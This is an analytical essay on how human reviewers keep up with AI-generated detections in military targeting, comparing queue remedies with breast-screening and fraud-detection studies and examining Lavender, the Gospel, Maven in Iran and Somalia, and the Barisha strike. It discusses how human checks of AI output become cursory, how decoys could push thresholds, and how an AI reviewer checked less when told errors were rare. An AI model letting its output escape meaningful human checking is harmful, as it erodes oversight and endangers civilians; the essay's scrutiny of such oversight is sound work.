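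In the last round, one of the specialists worked faster by looking only at the events the AI had suggested, accepting nearly all of them and leaving the rest of the recording unscored. This worked well because the AI was accurate in that round, but in several other rounds the same specialist did worse than the AI would have done alone.

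## Ways to shorten the queue and what each gives up

The sleep specialist worked faster by leaving part of the recording unread, and most ways of shortening a review queue also leave something unread. Written out, a team's load is

load = arrival rate × review time / number of reviewers

A commander can therefore lower the load by cutting arrivals, shortening reviews or adding reviewers. Changing the order of review doesn't change the load, but it affects which detections lapse. In the invented example, 20 reviewers each spend two minutes per detection and about 900 detections arrive an hour, so the load is 1.5. To keep up, the team has to cut its work by a third or grow by half.

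Delivering images faster gives reviewers fresher pictures but no more time to look at them. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now see them within minutes, with detections already marked.

### Sending reviewers fewer detections

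A stricter threshold immediately reduces the number of detections entering the queue and takes almost no effort to set. In the earlier example, it removed nine false detections for every real one lost. The lost real detections are hard to notice because reviewers never see them.

The best rule for sending cases to review depends on how many reviewers there are. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated fraud checks on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, where software passes each transfer, blocks it or holds it for an analyst. With a full team, a rule with fixed thresholds did better than one that took account of the queue. With half the team, that advantage disappeared. A targeting team could take account of its queue by raising its threshold for review as the queue grows and lowering it in quiet hours. But queues grow when the enemy is most active, so the team would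 miss the most targets then, and an enemy with enough decoys could push the threshold up on purpose.

Merging repeated detections of one object also cuts arrivals, and in principle it loses nothing. If the 900 detections an hour were 300 objects detected three times each, merging would reduce the load from 1.5 to 0.5. But the software may wrongly merge two lorries parked side by side into one entry, so nobody reviews the second. Worse, if a launcher and a bus pass under the same bridge, software that confuses their tracks could attach a reviewer's approval of the launcher to the bus. A team can guard against this by having someone confirm the object's identity after every break in tracking, but that brings back some of the work.

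No public figures show how much merging saves Maven's reviewers or how often it goes wrong. The nearest official number is in *National Security Space Programs* (Markham, 2026), testimony to Congress by NGA's deputy director. Markham said automated tools, including software that detects changes between images, do about 30 percent of basic analytic work. Cutting the example team's work by 30 percent would still leave its load at 1.05. Markham did not define basic analytic work, and said the time saved goes to more complex problems, so the tools may not shorten any queue.

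A third way to cut arrivals is to require a second sensor to confirm each detection before the software sends it to a reviewer. Suppose the second sensor confirms 80 percent of the real targets in the example and 10 percent of the false detections. Reviewers would then receive 580 detections an hour instead of 898, and 97 percent of them would be correct. Reviewers could just keep up, but they would never see the other 140 real targets detected each hour.

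Those 140 would not be a random selection. A heat sensor or a radio intercept cannot confirm a launcher parked under a net with its engine and radio off, so the rule lets the most careful enemies escape. The rule can also move the queue to the sensors, because each of the 898 detections an hour becomes a request for a second look. This is less of a problem where Maven's map already shows data from a second source, because software or a reviewer can compare the two without waiting for a new flight.

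Whitworth, NGA's former director, acknowledged that a threat foreseen by AI needs some corroboration before anyone briefs a combatant commander or the president on it (ExecutiveGov, 2025). Asking for corroboration at this later stage protects the decision without hiding quiet targets from image reviewers, but it doesn't shorten their queue.

### Putting the important ones first

Ranking by importance changes only the order of review. Suppose software labels 90 of the 898 detections an hour as missile launchers and the rest as lorries. If reviewers take the launchers first, they spend 15 percent of their time on them, and hardly any launchers wait. They have time for 510 of the 808 lorries, and the other 298 lapse. If they took everything in order of arrival, about 30 launchers would lapse each hour and about 30 more lorries would be reviewed, so ranking is a good trade, and it needs no extra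 staff.

Ranking depends on the software's labels being right. If the software mistakes a launcher for a lorry, the launcher goes to the back of the queue, and during a long overload reviewers may never reach it. Ranking therefore makes the software's worst mistakes harder to find. Markham reports strong demand from the combatant commands for tools to "rapidly triage" imagery, but gives no measure of how well the tools rank.

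### Lighter checks and deeper ones

Reviewers can also adjust how long they spend on each detection according to how it will be used. Counting lorries for a monthly report needs less care than choosing one to strike. If reviewers spent one minute on each of nine-tenths of the example's detections and four minutes on each of the rest, the average would be 78 seconds and the load would fall to 0.97.

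The risk is that information recorded for one purpose is later used for another. A lorry that an analyst counted in a hurry for the monthly report may prompt a target nomination weeks later. The record would have to show how carefully the analyst had checked the sighting, and the people developing the target would have to check it again.

Software can help with the deeper checks before a strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. It always searches the global no-strike list, and commanders choose the other data, the radius and how many times staff must run the check. The list can be out of date, so Palantir wants to add sources such as phone locations, social media and reports from aid groups. Users would have to confirm or reject what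 the software finds there, which would make the strike decision better informed but add another review queue.

The article reports a demonstration and gives no error rates. The people it quotes disagree over whether such checks suit large-scale combat. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, calls the tools very useful but would not use them against a Chinese invasion force, which might present thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. He argues that the most valuable targets in such a war would be in places like buried command centres, away from civilians. An unnamed defence official told the magazine that relying on speed puts civilians at much higher risk.

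### One reader or two

Breast screening provides the best evidence for varying the depth of checking. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every scan. In the MASAI trial, software gave each scan in one group a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

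A trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammography screening or standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results.

| | AI scores and marks | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers diagnosed after a clear screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
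| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44 percent. If every reading counts equally, that means about one scan in eight still had two readers.

The first row shows the trial's main result, and the difference there could be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that the new method was no more than 20 percent worse, and they did. The rise in the share of cancers caught is statistically significant. So radiologists did far less reading with no sign of harm and probably some benefit, and no one has shown as much for a targeting queue.

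The trial tested the scores and the marks together, so some of the benefit may come from the marks rather than from deciding who reads what. HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Mammograms Catch More Hard-to-Detect Breast Cancers, Clinical Trial Shows* reports that the researchers want to know whether AI would help less experienced radiologists. A military expanding its review teams in wartime would have many inexperienced reviewers.

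In MASAI, scans with high scores got a second reader because they were the likeliest to lead to a serious decision. Applying the same method to targeting would mean giving two reviewers to high-scoring detections, which are the most likely to end in a strike, and one to the rest. A targeting team could easily do the reverse, approving high-scoring detections with little or no review and spending reviewers' time on the doubtful ones.

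### How hospitals learn what they missed

The Swedish researchers could count their mistakes because a missed cancer usually grows until a doctor finds it. They followed the women for two years and counted the cancers found after a clear scan, 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other.

When a cancer appears between screenings, radiologists can go back to the woman's earlier scans. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists re-read the earlier scans of 429 such women and sorted them into those with no sign of cancer, those with minimal signs and those where the first readers had missed it. This separates readers' mistakes from cases where the scan didn't show enough to decide. Radiologists also learn about false alarms, because the women they recall have further tests.

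An army rarely finds out whether a reviewer was right. If a reviewer dismisses a launcher as a lorry, the launcher drives away and nobody learns of the mistake. When a lorry is accepted as a launcher, the strike may hide the mistake, as the Afghan damage assessments that missed civilian casualties suggest. The army can check reviewers' decisions on captured ground and in exercises, whose organisers know where every vehicle is. But an exercise only tests reviewers against the vehicles and tricks its organisers thought of.

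Even hospitals can take years to learn outcomes. The MASAI trial enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and finished following them three years later. In those three years, developers who retrained a detector every 90 days, as the 18th Airborne Corps' developers did, would have produced about twelve versions.

### Sample checks

An army could estimate how often its software makes mistakes by having people check a random sample of what it accepts or discards. This greatly reduces the number of items analysts must review, but most individual errors go uncaught. Suppose the software passes on 7,000 detections a day, and reviewers check 300 at random and find none false. By the statistical rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, which would mean 70 false detections a day. That is accurate enough for a monthly count of lorries, but it does not protect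 the owner of a lorry that the software has misidentified.

Sampling is more useful for finding out what the software discards. At the higher threshold in the earlier example, the software leaves out more than 99,000 objects an hour, 300 of them military. Reviewers would have to check about 330 at random to find one. It would be more efficient to sample the objects that scored between the two thresholds, where one in ten is military. Checking 50 of those would take 20 reviewers five minutes and turn up about five missed targets. If all five were of one type, the team would have found a weakness in the detector that reviewing the main queue would not reveal.

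The result can be no more accurate than the reviewers. A decoy that fools them in the main queue will also fool them in the sample, so some sampled items need to be checked against a second source.

### More reviewers, or better-timed ones

The example team could also grow. Thirty reviewers could judge 900 detections an hour, and 33 could do so at a load of 0.91. This is the only remedy that shortens the queue without hiding detections or rushing reviewers, but trained analysts are scarce. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that in Iraq and Afghanistan "scaling operations meant scaling people", and presented Maven as the solution.

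Sharing reviewers is cheaper than hiring them. Markham says NGA has more than 15,000 staff at over 200 sites, with people in every combatant command, and is setting up regional data centres where different teams can work together. Not all staff are image analysts, but a busy command could in principle borrow reviewers from a quiet one. Distant reviewers may not know what normal traffic looks like in a town, and they depend on a data link that the enemy may cut. In a large war, several commands may be busy at once.

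Rescheduling shifts can shorten the queue without adding staff hours. Analysts in the Pix simulation had 30 minutes by day and 60 at night to check a suspicious transfer before it went through. When Zeimarani and colleagues scheduled the same staff hours to match when transfers arrived, the share of alerts that expired unchecked fell from 52 percent to 2 percent. People send money at predictable times of day. Satellites also pass overhead on schedule, so some of that gain should carry over to image review, but shift planners don't know when an enemy offensive will come.

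The Pix study also shows that somebody has to decide what happens to an item that nobody reviews. Brazil's rules let an unreviewed payment go ahead. In targeting, the safe default for civilians is that an unchecked detection cannot become a target.

Cyber defence has better data on keeping staff in reserve. Large organisations run centres where analysts check software alerts about possible attacks, many of which are false alarms. Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Two Can Play That Game*, simulated one such centre, using figures from earlier work with the US Army Research Laboratory. On average, 1,919 alerts arrive each hour and the analysts can check 1,920, a load of 0.9995. An extra analyst can check 240 an hour, or one every 15 seconds. In this first check, the analyst only decides how serious the alert is and whether it needs a detailed inspection.

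Running so close to the limit is less reckless than it looks, because the capacity figure assumes that analysts spend only 80 percent of their time on alerts and the rest on reports, training and writing the signatures that sensors use to recognise attacks. When alerts surge, managers first move that remaining time to alerts, then help to check alerts themselves, and then call in extra analysts. If the regular staff worked only on alerts, they could check 2,400 an hour, which would put the load at 0.8. In the simulation, the defence generally held as long as an attacker could not add more alerts than the centre had spare capacity to inspect.

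The same reserve would help the example team recover from a burst much faster. If judging 600 detections an hour also takes 80 percent of the reviewers' time, the team could judge 750 by using the other 20 percent. A four-hour burst at 900 an hour would then leave a backlog of 600 instead of 1,200. If arrivals fell to 540 an hour afterward, the team would clear the backlog in about three hours instead of 20.

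But the reserve only works if managers give the time back afterwards. A cyber centre that used it every day would stop training its analysts and updating its signatures, and would probably face more false alerts later. In targeting, the equivalent work is labelling images to retrain the detector. The cyber centre also has a longer deadline. It accepts an average of up to four hours to deal with an alert, by which time most vehicles could have moved.

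### Language models that summarise or pre-screen

Large language models can summarise detections so that reviews take less time, or choose which detections people see so that fewer enter the queue. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, has said the models can absorb thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. A reviewer might then read that twelve launchers moved north overnight, instead of opening hundreds of individual detections.

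A language model's summary is only as accurate as the detections behind it. If the model works only from the detector's labels and not the pictures, it cannot correct a report of twelve launchers when four were grain lorries. The summary may even make the false detections more convincing, because twelve marks moving along one road look like a convoy. A reviewer can check the summary by opening every picture, but this saves little time, and trusting the summary instead leaves the review to the model.

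A model that examines the pictures could act as a second checker. It would be most useful if it made different mistakes from the detector, which is less likely if developers trained both on similar images. It would also need to be told appropriately how often to expect errors, since Lijo's AI reviewer checked far less once it was told that they were rare.

The public evidence covers speed but not accuracy. An NGA official claimed a fivefold gain in targeting from language models, and Markham says that some commands report finding objects up to 80 percent faster with NGA Maven as a whole. A useful test would give reviewers images with known answers, with and without the model's summary, and record both their errors and the time they take. No such test of Maven appears to be public.

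### Release without review

The most drastic remedy is to release some of the software's output with no human check. NGA already does this with some intelligence reports. In June 2025 Whitworth announced that the agency had begun putting a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), on such products. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that software fills in each label, which shows whether software analysed the image, sent out the report or both. Whitworth said that commanders, the defence secretary and the president need this information to judge the risk and ask further questions.

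The label leaves checking to the reader. The president is less skilled than an analyst at judging satellite images, and may not have the image. But a reader who knows that no analyst has checked a report can ask for a check, so analysts spend their time on the few reports that somebody intends to use.

This makes sense for an intelligence report that counts ships in a harbour, because the next picture or another source may correct a wrong count before anyone acts on it. A strike decision concerns one object at one moment, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. Whitworth made a similar distinction, saying that for targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, a model may need to be "humble enough to accept that a human needs to double check". At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain* event, he said that fully autonomous targeting was not the American way of war for offensive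 operations, though it probably was for defensive ones.

This distinction is harder to maintain in a shared system. A machine-generated report can appear as a mark on the same map that targeting staff use, and a planner may copy the location into a target folder without the label. A sensible rule would keep the label attached to the location until a person has checked it. NGA has not released the label's full text or any account of how it works in other systems.

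The closest medical parallel is a Spanish breast-screening trial reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography* (2026). Its software cleared low-risk scans with no human reader and sent the rest to two radiologists with AI support. The trial used both this method and normal double reading on the same 31,301 women. Compared with double reading, the method cut radiologists' work by 63.6 percent and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But it also recalled 14.8 percent more women for further tests, which did not meet the trial's standard and moved some of the work to other doctors.

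The Spanish software did the equivalent of dismissing detections automatically, but a person still examined every scan that could lead to treatment. The trial therefore supports letting targeting software discard its least likely detections, provided that someone measures what it discards. It does not support sending the most likely ones straight to a strike.

### The triage trap

Most of these remedies work by keeping something from a reviewer or a commander. In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, warns that software can filter a commander's options before the commander begins to choose. For example, a screen may show one building as the best target after the software has removed the other buildings, the other explanations of the evidence and perhaps the option of not striking. The commander can then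 only approve or refuse.

Automation bias is a different failure, in which a commander sees several possible targets and picks the wrong one because the software recommended it. Talbert counts the 2003 Patriot accidents as automation bias because the crews gave too little weight to contrary evidence in front of them. Training people to doubt the software can reduce this bias, but it cannot help a commander weigh a target that never appeared on the screen.

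Talbert points to reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli AI targeting system, spent little time on each proposed target, and that decoys drew strikes away from real forces in Chinese exercises. The most detailed case comes from a training exercise in which Talbert played on the enemy side. An AI system was monitoring hotel cameras for a role-player, who left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. The system ranked that camera low and better matches elsewhere higher. Another sensor later suggested that the person had left, and an analyst who rewound the video recognised the walk. Talbert offers this as an illustration rather than proof, but it does show how a team can notice a target that the software ranked low, since the analyst had a second source of information and could still view the low-ranked video.

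Commanders also missed options before AI. When seven-person teams got through 15 percent of the Predator video, whatever was in the other 85 percent never reached a commander. Software that examines all of it may give commanders more choices than they had before. The new danger is that a filter hides the same kinds of object every time. An enemy who works out which kinds can use them to avoid detection, and a commander who sees only the filtered results has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

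### Delays on purpose

Talbert's main proposal is that military doctrine should specify when software must show alternative targets, competing explanations or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer. This requirement would increase the staff's workload, which the other remedies reduce. If the software in the example had to show two alternatives with each of its 70 nominations an hour, staff would have 140 alternatives an hour to consider as well.

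Talbert also proposes three deliberate delays for the people who use the software:

- The person who finds a target should not be the one who authorises the strike. A unit too small for this could take a short break before deciding or have someone else verify the target. Talbert admits that separating the jobs can strain manpower and slow things down.
- The software should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement. This should stop the number from steering the judgement. Talbert accepts that it has a cost but expects little delay if units use it selectively. Questioning a target should also take no more clicks than approving it.
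- Before authorising a strike, the decision-maker should give a one-sentence reason why this target meets the criteria now. If no clear reason comes, the strike waits. Talbert warns that under pressure this can turn into a ritual.

The sleep-recording study gives the second proposal some support, since specialists in it tended to do better when they used the AI after making their own judgement. No test of all the proposals together in a targeting cell appears to be public. Talbert expects people to find ways round the delays, and he would relax the delays in missile defence or against drone swarms, where waiting even seconds can be fatal. He argues that they belong in deliberate or strategic strikes, where a mistake is irreversible and there is usually time to think.

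The staff time needed depends heavily on where in the process the delay comes. If giving a reason takes 30 seconds, asking for one at each of the example's 898 detections would take seven and a half hours of staff time every hour, compared with 35 minutes for the 70 nominations.

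## What recent wars show about human checking

One Israeli intelligence officer describes spending less than thirty seconds checking a target in Gaza. A check that short does not prove there was a backlog, because a reviewer with nothing waiting may also look briefly if the rules require nothing more. Evidence of a backlog would include nominations that waited for hours or lapsed before anyone opened them. Public accounts of recent wars contain plenty about strikes, deaths and speed, but very little about nominations waiting for review.

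### The Gospel

Israeli intelligence has used two systems in Gaza to suggest what to attack. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) picks out buildings and other structures, and Lavender picks out people. Both combine many kinds of intelligence, so an analyst receives something closer to a proposed target than to an object marked on a satellite image.

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation published with the Israeli outlet Local Call in November 2023, quotes an interview with Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military. Kochavi said the military's AI-based target centre made 100 new targets a day in the 2021 war, compared with 50 a year at times in the past. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) gives a lower estimate, in which 20 officers used to produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days and the AI can suggest about 200 in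 10 to 12 days. That is at most 20 a day, a fifth of Kochavi's figure, so the two sources may be counting different things.

Intelligence officers told +972 that at 100 to 200 strikes a day, the Israeli air force had nothing of military value left to hit after three weeks of war in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In the 2023 war, Israel bombed 2,687 targets in the first five days and more than 22,000 by mid-December, an average of about 320 a day. Israel Hayom (2024), summarising an investigation by The New York Times, reports that the military used up its database of vetted targets and then turned to a new AI system.

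Aircraft were available but approved targets were scarce, which puts pressure on reviewers to approve more even if they have no backlog. A source in the target centre told +972 that staff worked from a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth and believed their superiors judged them by the number they produced. A former officer said that a person looked at each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it.

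### Lavender and the 20-second check

The same outlets reported on Lavender in April 2024, in an article that TRANSCEND Media Service reprinted as *‘Lavender’* (2024). Their sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets.

According to the officers, developers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and the software looked for the same characteristics in other people. It scored almost all of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. The army chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it went on a list of possible targets, which held about 37,000 people at its peak.

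For about the first two weeks, Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. Staff then checked several hundred of its suggestions by hand and found that 90 percent of the people had links to Hamas. After that, the officers say, the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. They still had to confirm that each target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. An officer whom the article calls B. said this took him 20 seconds, since it is easy to tell a man's voice from a woman's. Staff also estimated how many civilians a strike would kill, and a program called Where's Daddy? alerted them when a target came home.

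These claims don't all have the same support. Four sources gave the figure of 37,000, and the article cites several for the claim that the only check was whether the target was male. The 20-second figure seems to be B.'s description of his own habit. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a later podcast, the reporter Yuval Abraham said that for many months, confirming that the target was a man remained the only review of Lavender's choice.

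If the officers are right, what a reviewer checks matters more than how long the check takes. B. said the most common mistake came when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. That man would pass the check even if B. listened for 20 minutes. To catch the mistake, B. would have needed a different source, such as evidence of who was carrying the phone that day. For men wrongly on the list, the error curve therefore stays close to 100 percent however long the reviewer looks.

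An error rate of 10 percent on a list of 37,000 would mean that 3,700 people were wrongly listed, even by the army's own standard. The true number at the peak was probably higher. Israel estimated at the time that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, so even if Lavender had identified all of them, they would have made up only 81 percent of the list. Some of the rest could have been members of Islamic Jihad, a smaller group that Lavender was also used to identify, and the estimate of Hamas's size may be too low.

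The error rate also depended on the threshold, which changed. B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to flag civil defence workers and police officers. The hand-checked sample provides little evidence about names that a lower threshold added later. Another officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

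A team with a queue of cases to review would normally raise its threshold for flagging them, so that fewer come in. Lowering the threshold makes sense only if reviewers can take on more work or if nobody expects them to examine each case properly.

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military denies most of this account. In its reply, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups and holds no list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. Under its directives, analysts must independently examine each target.

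A longer IDF statement (2024), updated in October 2026, adds that an authorised intelligence officer must approve any target an analyst identifies, and that an operational commander then decides whether to strike. Neither Lavender nor the Gospel may be the sole basis for identifying a target, and each strike needs its own assessment of expected civilian harm.

The two accounts are partly about different things, because the military describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) calls them at least partly consistent. Officers can check a target for only 20 seconds under a rule that requires an independent examination if nobody enforces the rule. Records of who opened which file, and for how long, would help greatly to settle the dispute. The military gives no review times or error rates in either statement.

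The accounts conflict more directly about the software. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a system that compares people with lists of known militants, ranks the results and applies a threshold. The speaker said that the army had used it in the 2021 war and that people make the final decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the military has no system for predicting whether a person is a terrorist, unless it had stopped using the system or makes a fine distinction between ranking and predicting.

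Other reporting supports the officers' claim that standards loosened, but does not confirm how long a check took. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who helped choose and vet targets, according to an agency report in Country News. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules of engagement changed after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, but said its forces had kept to the law.

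*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, concludes that the military seems to have used AI tools more for speed than for accuracy. It also acknowledges that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

### How many hours the checks would take

Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Twenty people could do it in a little over ten hours each, so it is hard to explain such short checks by a staff shortage alone.

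Kochavi said the target centre employed hundreds of officers and soldiers. For illustration, the table assumes that 200 of them were available for this work.

| Time per name | Total work for 37,000 names | Time for 200 reviewers working eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | about one hour |
| 2 minutes | 1,233 hours | about six hours |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 23 days |
| 1 working day | 296,000 hours | 185 days |

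A shortage of analysts is easier to see in comparison with the old method. Before the war, officers had to cross-check evidence that a person was a senior member of Hamas, then find out where he lived and when he was at home. That was feasible for a few dozen commanders. The estimate in OPB's report implies that each target once took one officer 60 to 120 days. At that pace, 200 officers would have needed at least 30 years for 37,000 names, although the estimate may cover a different kind of target and includes finding targets as well as checking them.

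The army could not have investigated everyone in the old way, but it had many options between 20 seconds and several months per name. An hour per name would have allowed reviewers to look for a second source. Some of the people would have moved or changed phones in the meantime, and analysts had other work, but those drawbacks are small because the army went on using the list for months.

One officer said that verification was worth an analyst's hours for a senior commander, but that for a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". He also said that a war leaves no time to investigate everyone. He was combining a shortage of analysts' time with a judgement about how much harm a mistake does. In the stopping rule, that judgement amounts to giving *K*, the harm of a wrongful acceptance, a low value for junior targets. Yet a mistake about a supposed junior militant could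 kill an uninvolved man and his family at home. Two of the officers said that the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target.

B.'s own workload also suggests that policy kept the checks short. He said he did dozens of these male-only checks a day. Sixty would have taken him 20 minutes, though other work may have filled the rest of his day.

Some experts, including Asaf Lubin, a law professor and former Israeli intelligence analyst, argue that numbers alone ruled out real review (Arab News, *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare*). But at 320 strikes a day, the same 200 reviewers would have had five hours for each target struck. Lubin's argument is stronger if the software proposed many more targets than the air force hit, or if far fewer people were available to review them.

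The closest thing to a documented backlog in Gaza involves intercepted conversations. The Jerusalem Post, drawing on reporting by The Washington Post, says that the volume of intercepts sometimes overwhelmed Unit 8200's analysts. An internal audit found that software meant to help had trouble with words such as *batikh*, Arabic for watermelon, which Hamas members also used to mean a bomb. There is no figure for how many intercepts waited or for how long.

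NZ Herald cites a former senior military official who said that reports to senior leaders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or from AI, which made it difficult to evaluate. This makes the audit more important, because a commander reading such a report cannot tell which findings need another look. The American label for machine-generated intelligence reports is meant to prevent this problem.

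### Iran

American forces struck at least 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026. In May, Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that the Maven Smart System and a related data platform had "in just weeks" enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets. If that took six weeks, the average was about 310 a day, less than a third of the first day's total.

Staff could have done much of the work for that first day's strikes long before the war. A headquarters, runway or radar station doesn't move, so staff can study it for months, choose where each weapon should hit and add it to a target list. A team that prepared 11 such targets a day for three months would have about 1,000 ready. In that case, the number of strikes on the opening day would depend on aircraft, missiles and coordination, and would be almost no evidence of how quickly people can judge a new detection.

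A newly detected missile launcher puts quite different demands on a team, because the detection arrives without warning, may be out of date within minutes, and competes for attention with other detections that arrive at the same time. To learn about queues from the Iran campaign, an outsider would need to know how many of the 13,000 targets were mobile, when software or people first detected each one, and how many other mobile targets escaped before review. Stanley's total does not separate mobile targets from fixed ones.

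Even when targets are prepared in advance, there can be a rush just before an attack, because someone should check a recent picture of each one. At 15 minutes each, rechecking 1,000 targets takes 250 hours, or about 31 eight-hour shifts. Commanders who set the date of an attack in advance can spread that work out. If the order comes suddenly, they have to find the staff, delay some strikes or rely on the older files.

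Official claims about timing don't show how long people spent on review either. Stanley told Congress that the software had compressed targeting timelines from "days into seconds". He later said in the same statement that synchronising targeting in the Middle East had gone from taking weeks to taking hours. The two claims may describe different tasks, since matching a weapon to a target on a screen can take seconds while coordinating a whole command takes hours. He did not say where either measurement starts or ends, or how much of the time saved came from human checks.

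Stanley also reported four times as many users and eight times as much AI data consumed per day, or about twice as much per user. This is only weak evidence that reviewers' workload is rising, because most of the users probably aren't reviewers and the software may condense the data before anyone sees it.

### The school in Minab

The February 2026 strike on the school in Minab shows how a target prepared in advance can be wrong. According to The Decoder, an analyst noted changes at the building in 2019, but the note never reached the official target database, so it went unused for more than six years.

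The next reviewer needed a current photograph or the analyst's note. More time with the same database entry would not have helped. The error had also been in the files since at least 2019, which makes a delay of minutes in a review queue trivial by comparison.

The claim that officials ignored warnings to re-verify old intelligence has weaker support because it rests on CNN's sources. If the claim is true, the command knew it had a backlog of old entries and chose to strike without clearing it. That backlog would be the closest thing to a review queue in the Iran campaign, though it would hold old files rather than new detections.

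Semafor's report blamed people, not AI, for the strike. In the public accounts, the known error was in the database and did not come from software mistaking a school for a military building. AI may still have played some part. Stanley credits Maven with supporting strikes across the campaign, so the school's entry could have passed through its map before reaching an aircraft or missile crew. In that case, the software would have helped people act faster on an old mistake. Members of Congress have since sought answers and new rules, but stricter limits on detection software alone would not have corrected the database.

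### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, published the only before-and-after comparison of Maven's use in a war zone. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses December 2017 as the dividing line because, according to Manson's book, Maven's image-recognition software arrived that month at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, which cover alleged American strikes in the two years before and the two years after.

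| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came with the rise in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

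The increase in harm per strike is much less certain than the increase in total harm. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, the gap could easily be due to chance. A single strike on a crowded building could also change the average number of deaths considerably.

Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused the rise. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began to use private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the danger of each one.

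Maven may also have had little influence on which targets analysts chose for at least part of the "after" period, because its first trial in Somalia went so badly that they soon stopped using it. Manson reports that the first models' accuracy fell below 30 percent in new terrain, and at times below 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of footage from there.

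A better comparison would separate strikes that used Maven from those that didn't, under the same rules and in similar places. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi considers it almost impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The analysis is still good evidence against the claim that AI had visibly made the campaign safer. But it has no data on detections, reviewers or review times, so it can't show whether there was a review queue.

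According to Bot Mutiny, Palantir responded that its technology is critical to deterring war and protecting civilians. The quoted reply did not dispute particular figures, and the published account includes no response from the Pentagon. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. By 3 December 2026, the command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia that year, compared with an average of about 77 a year in the later Airwars period.

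### One detection in Barisha

One case from Syria shows more about the human check than the Somali totals do. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most surveillance focused on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

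Shabibi links this detection to a vehicle carrying three men who had finished a day's work at an olive press. The attack killed two of them, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat told NPR, the American public broadcaster, that they were civilians on their way home. The American military rejected his claim. After an NPR investigation, it opened a second review but never released the results.

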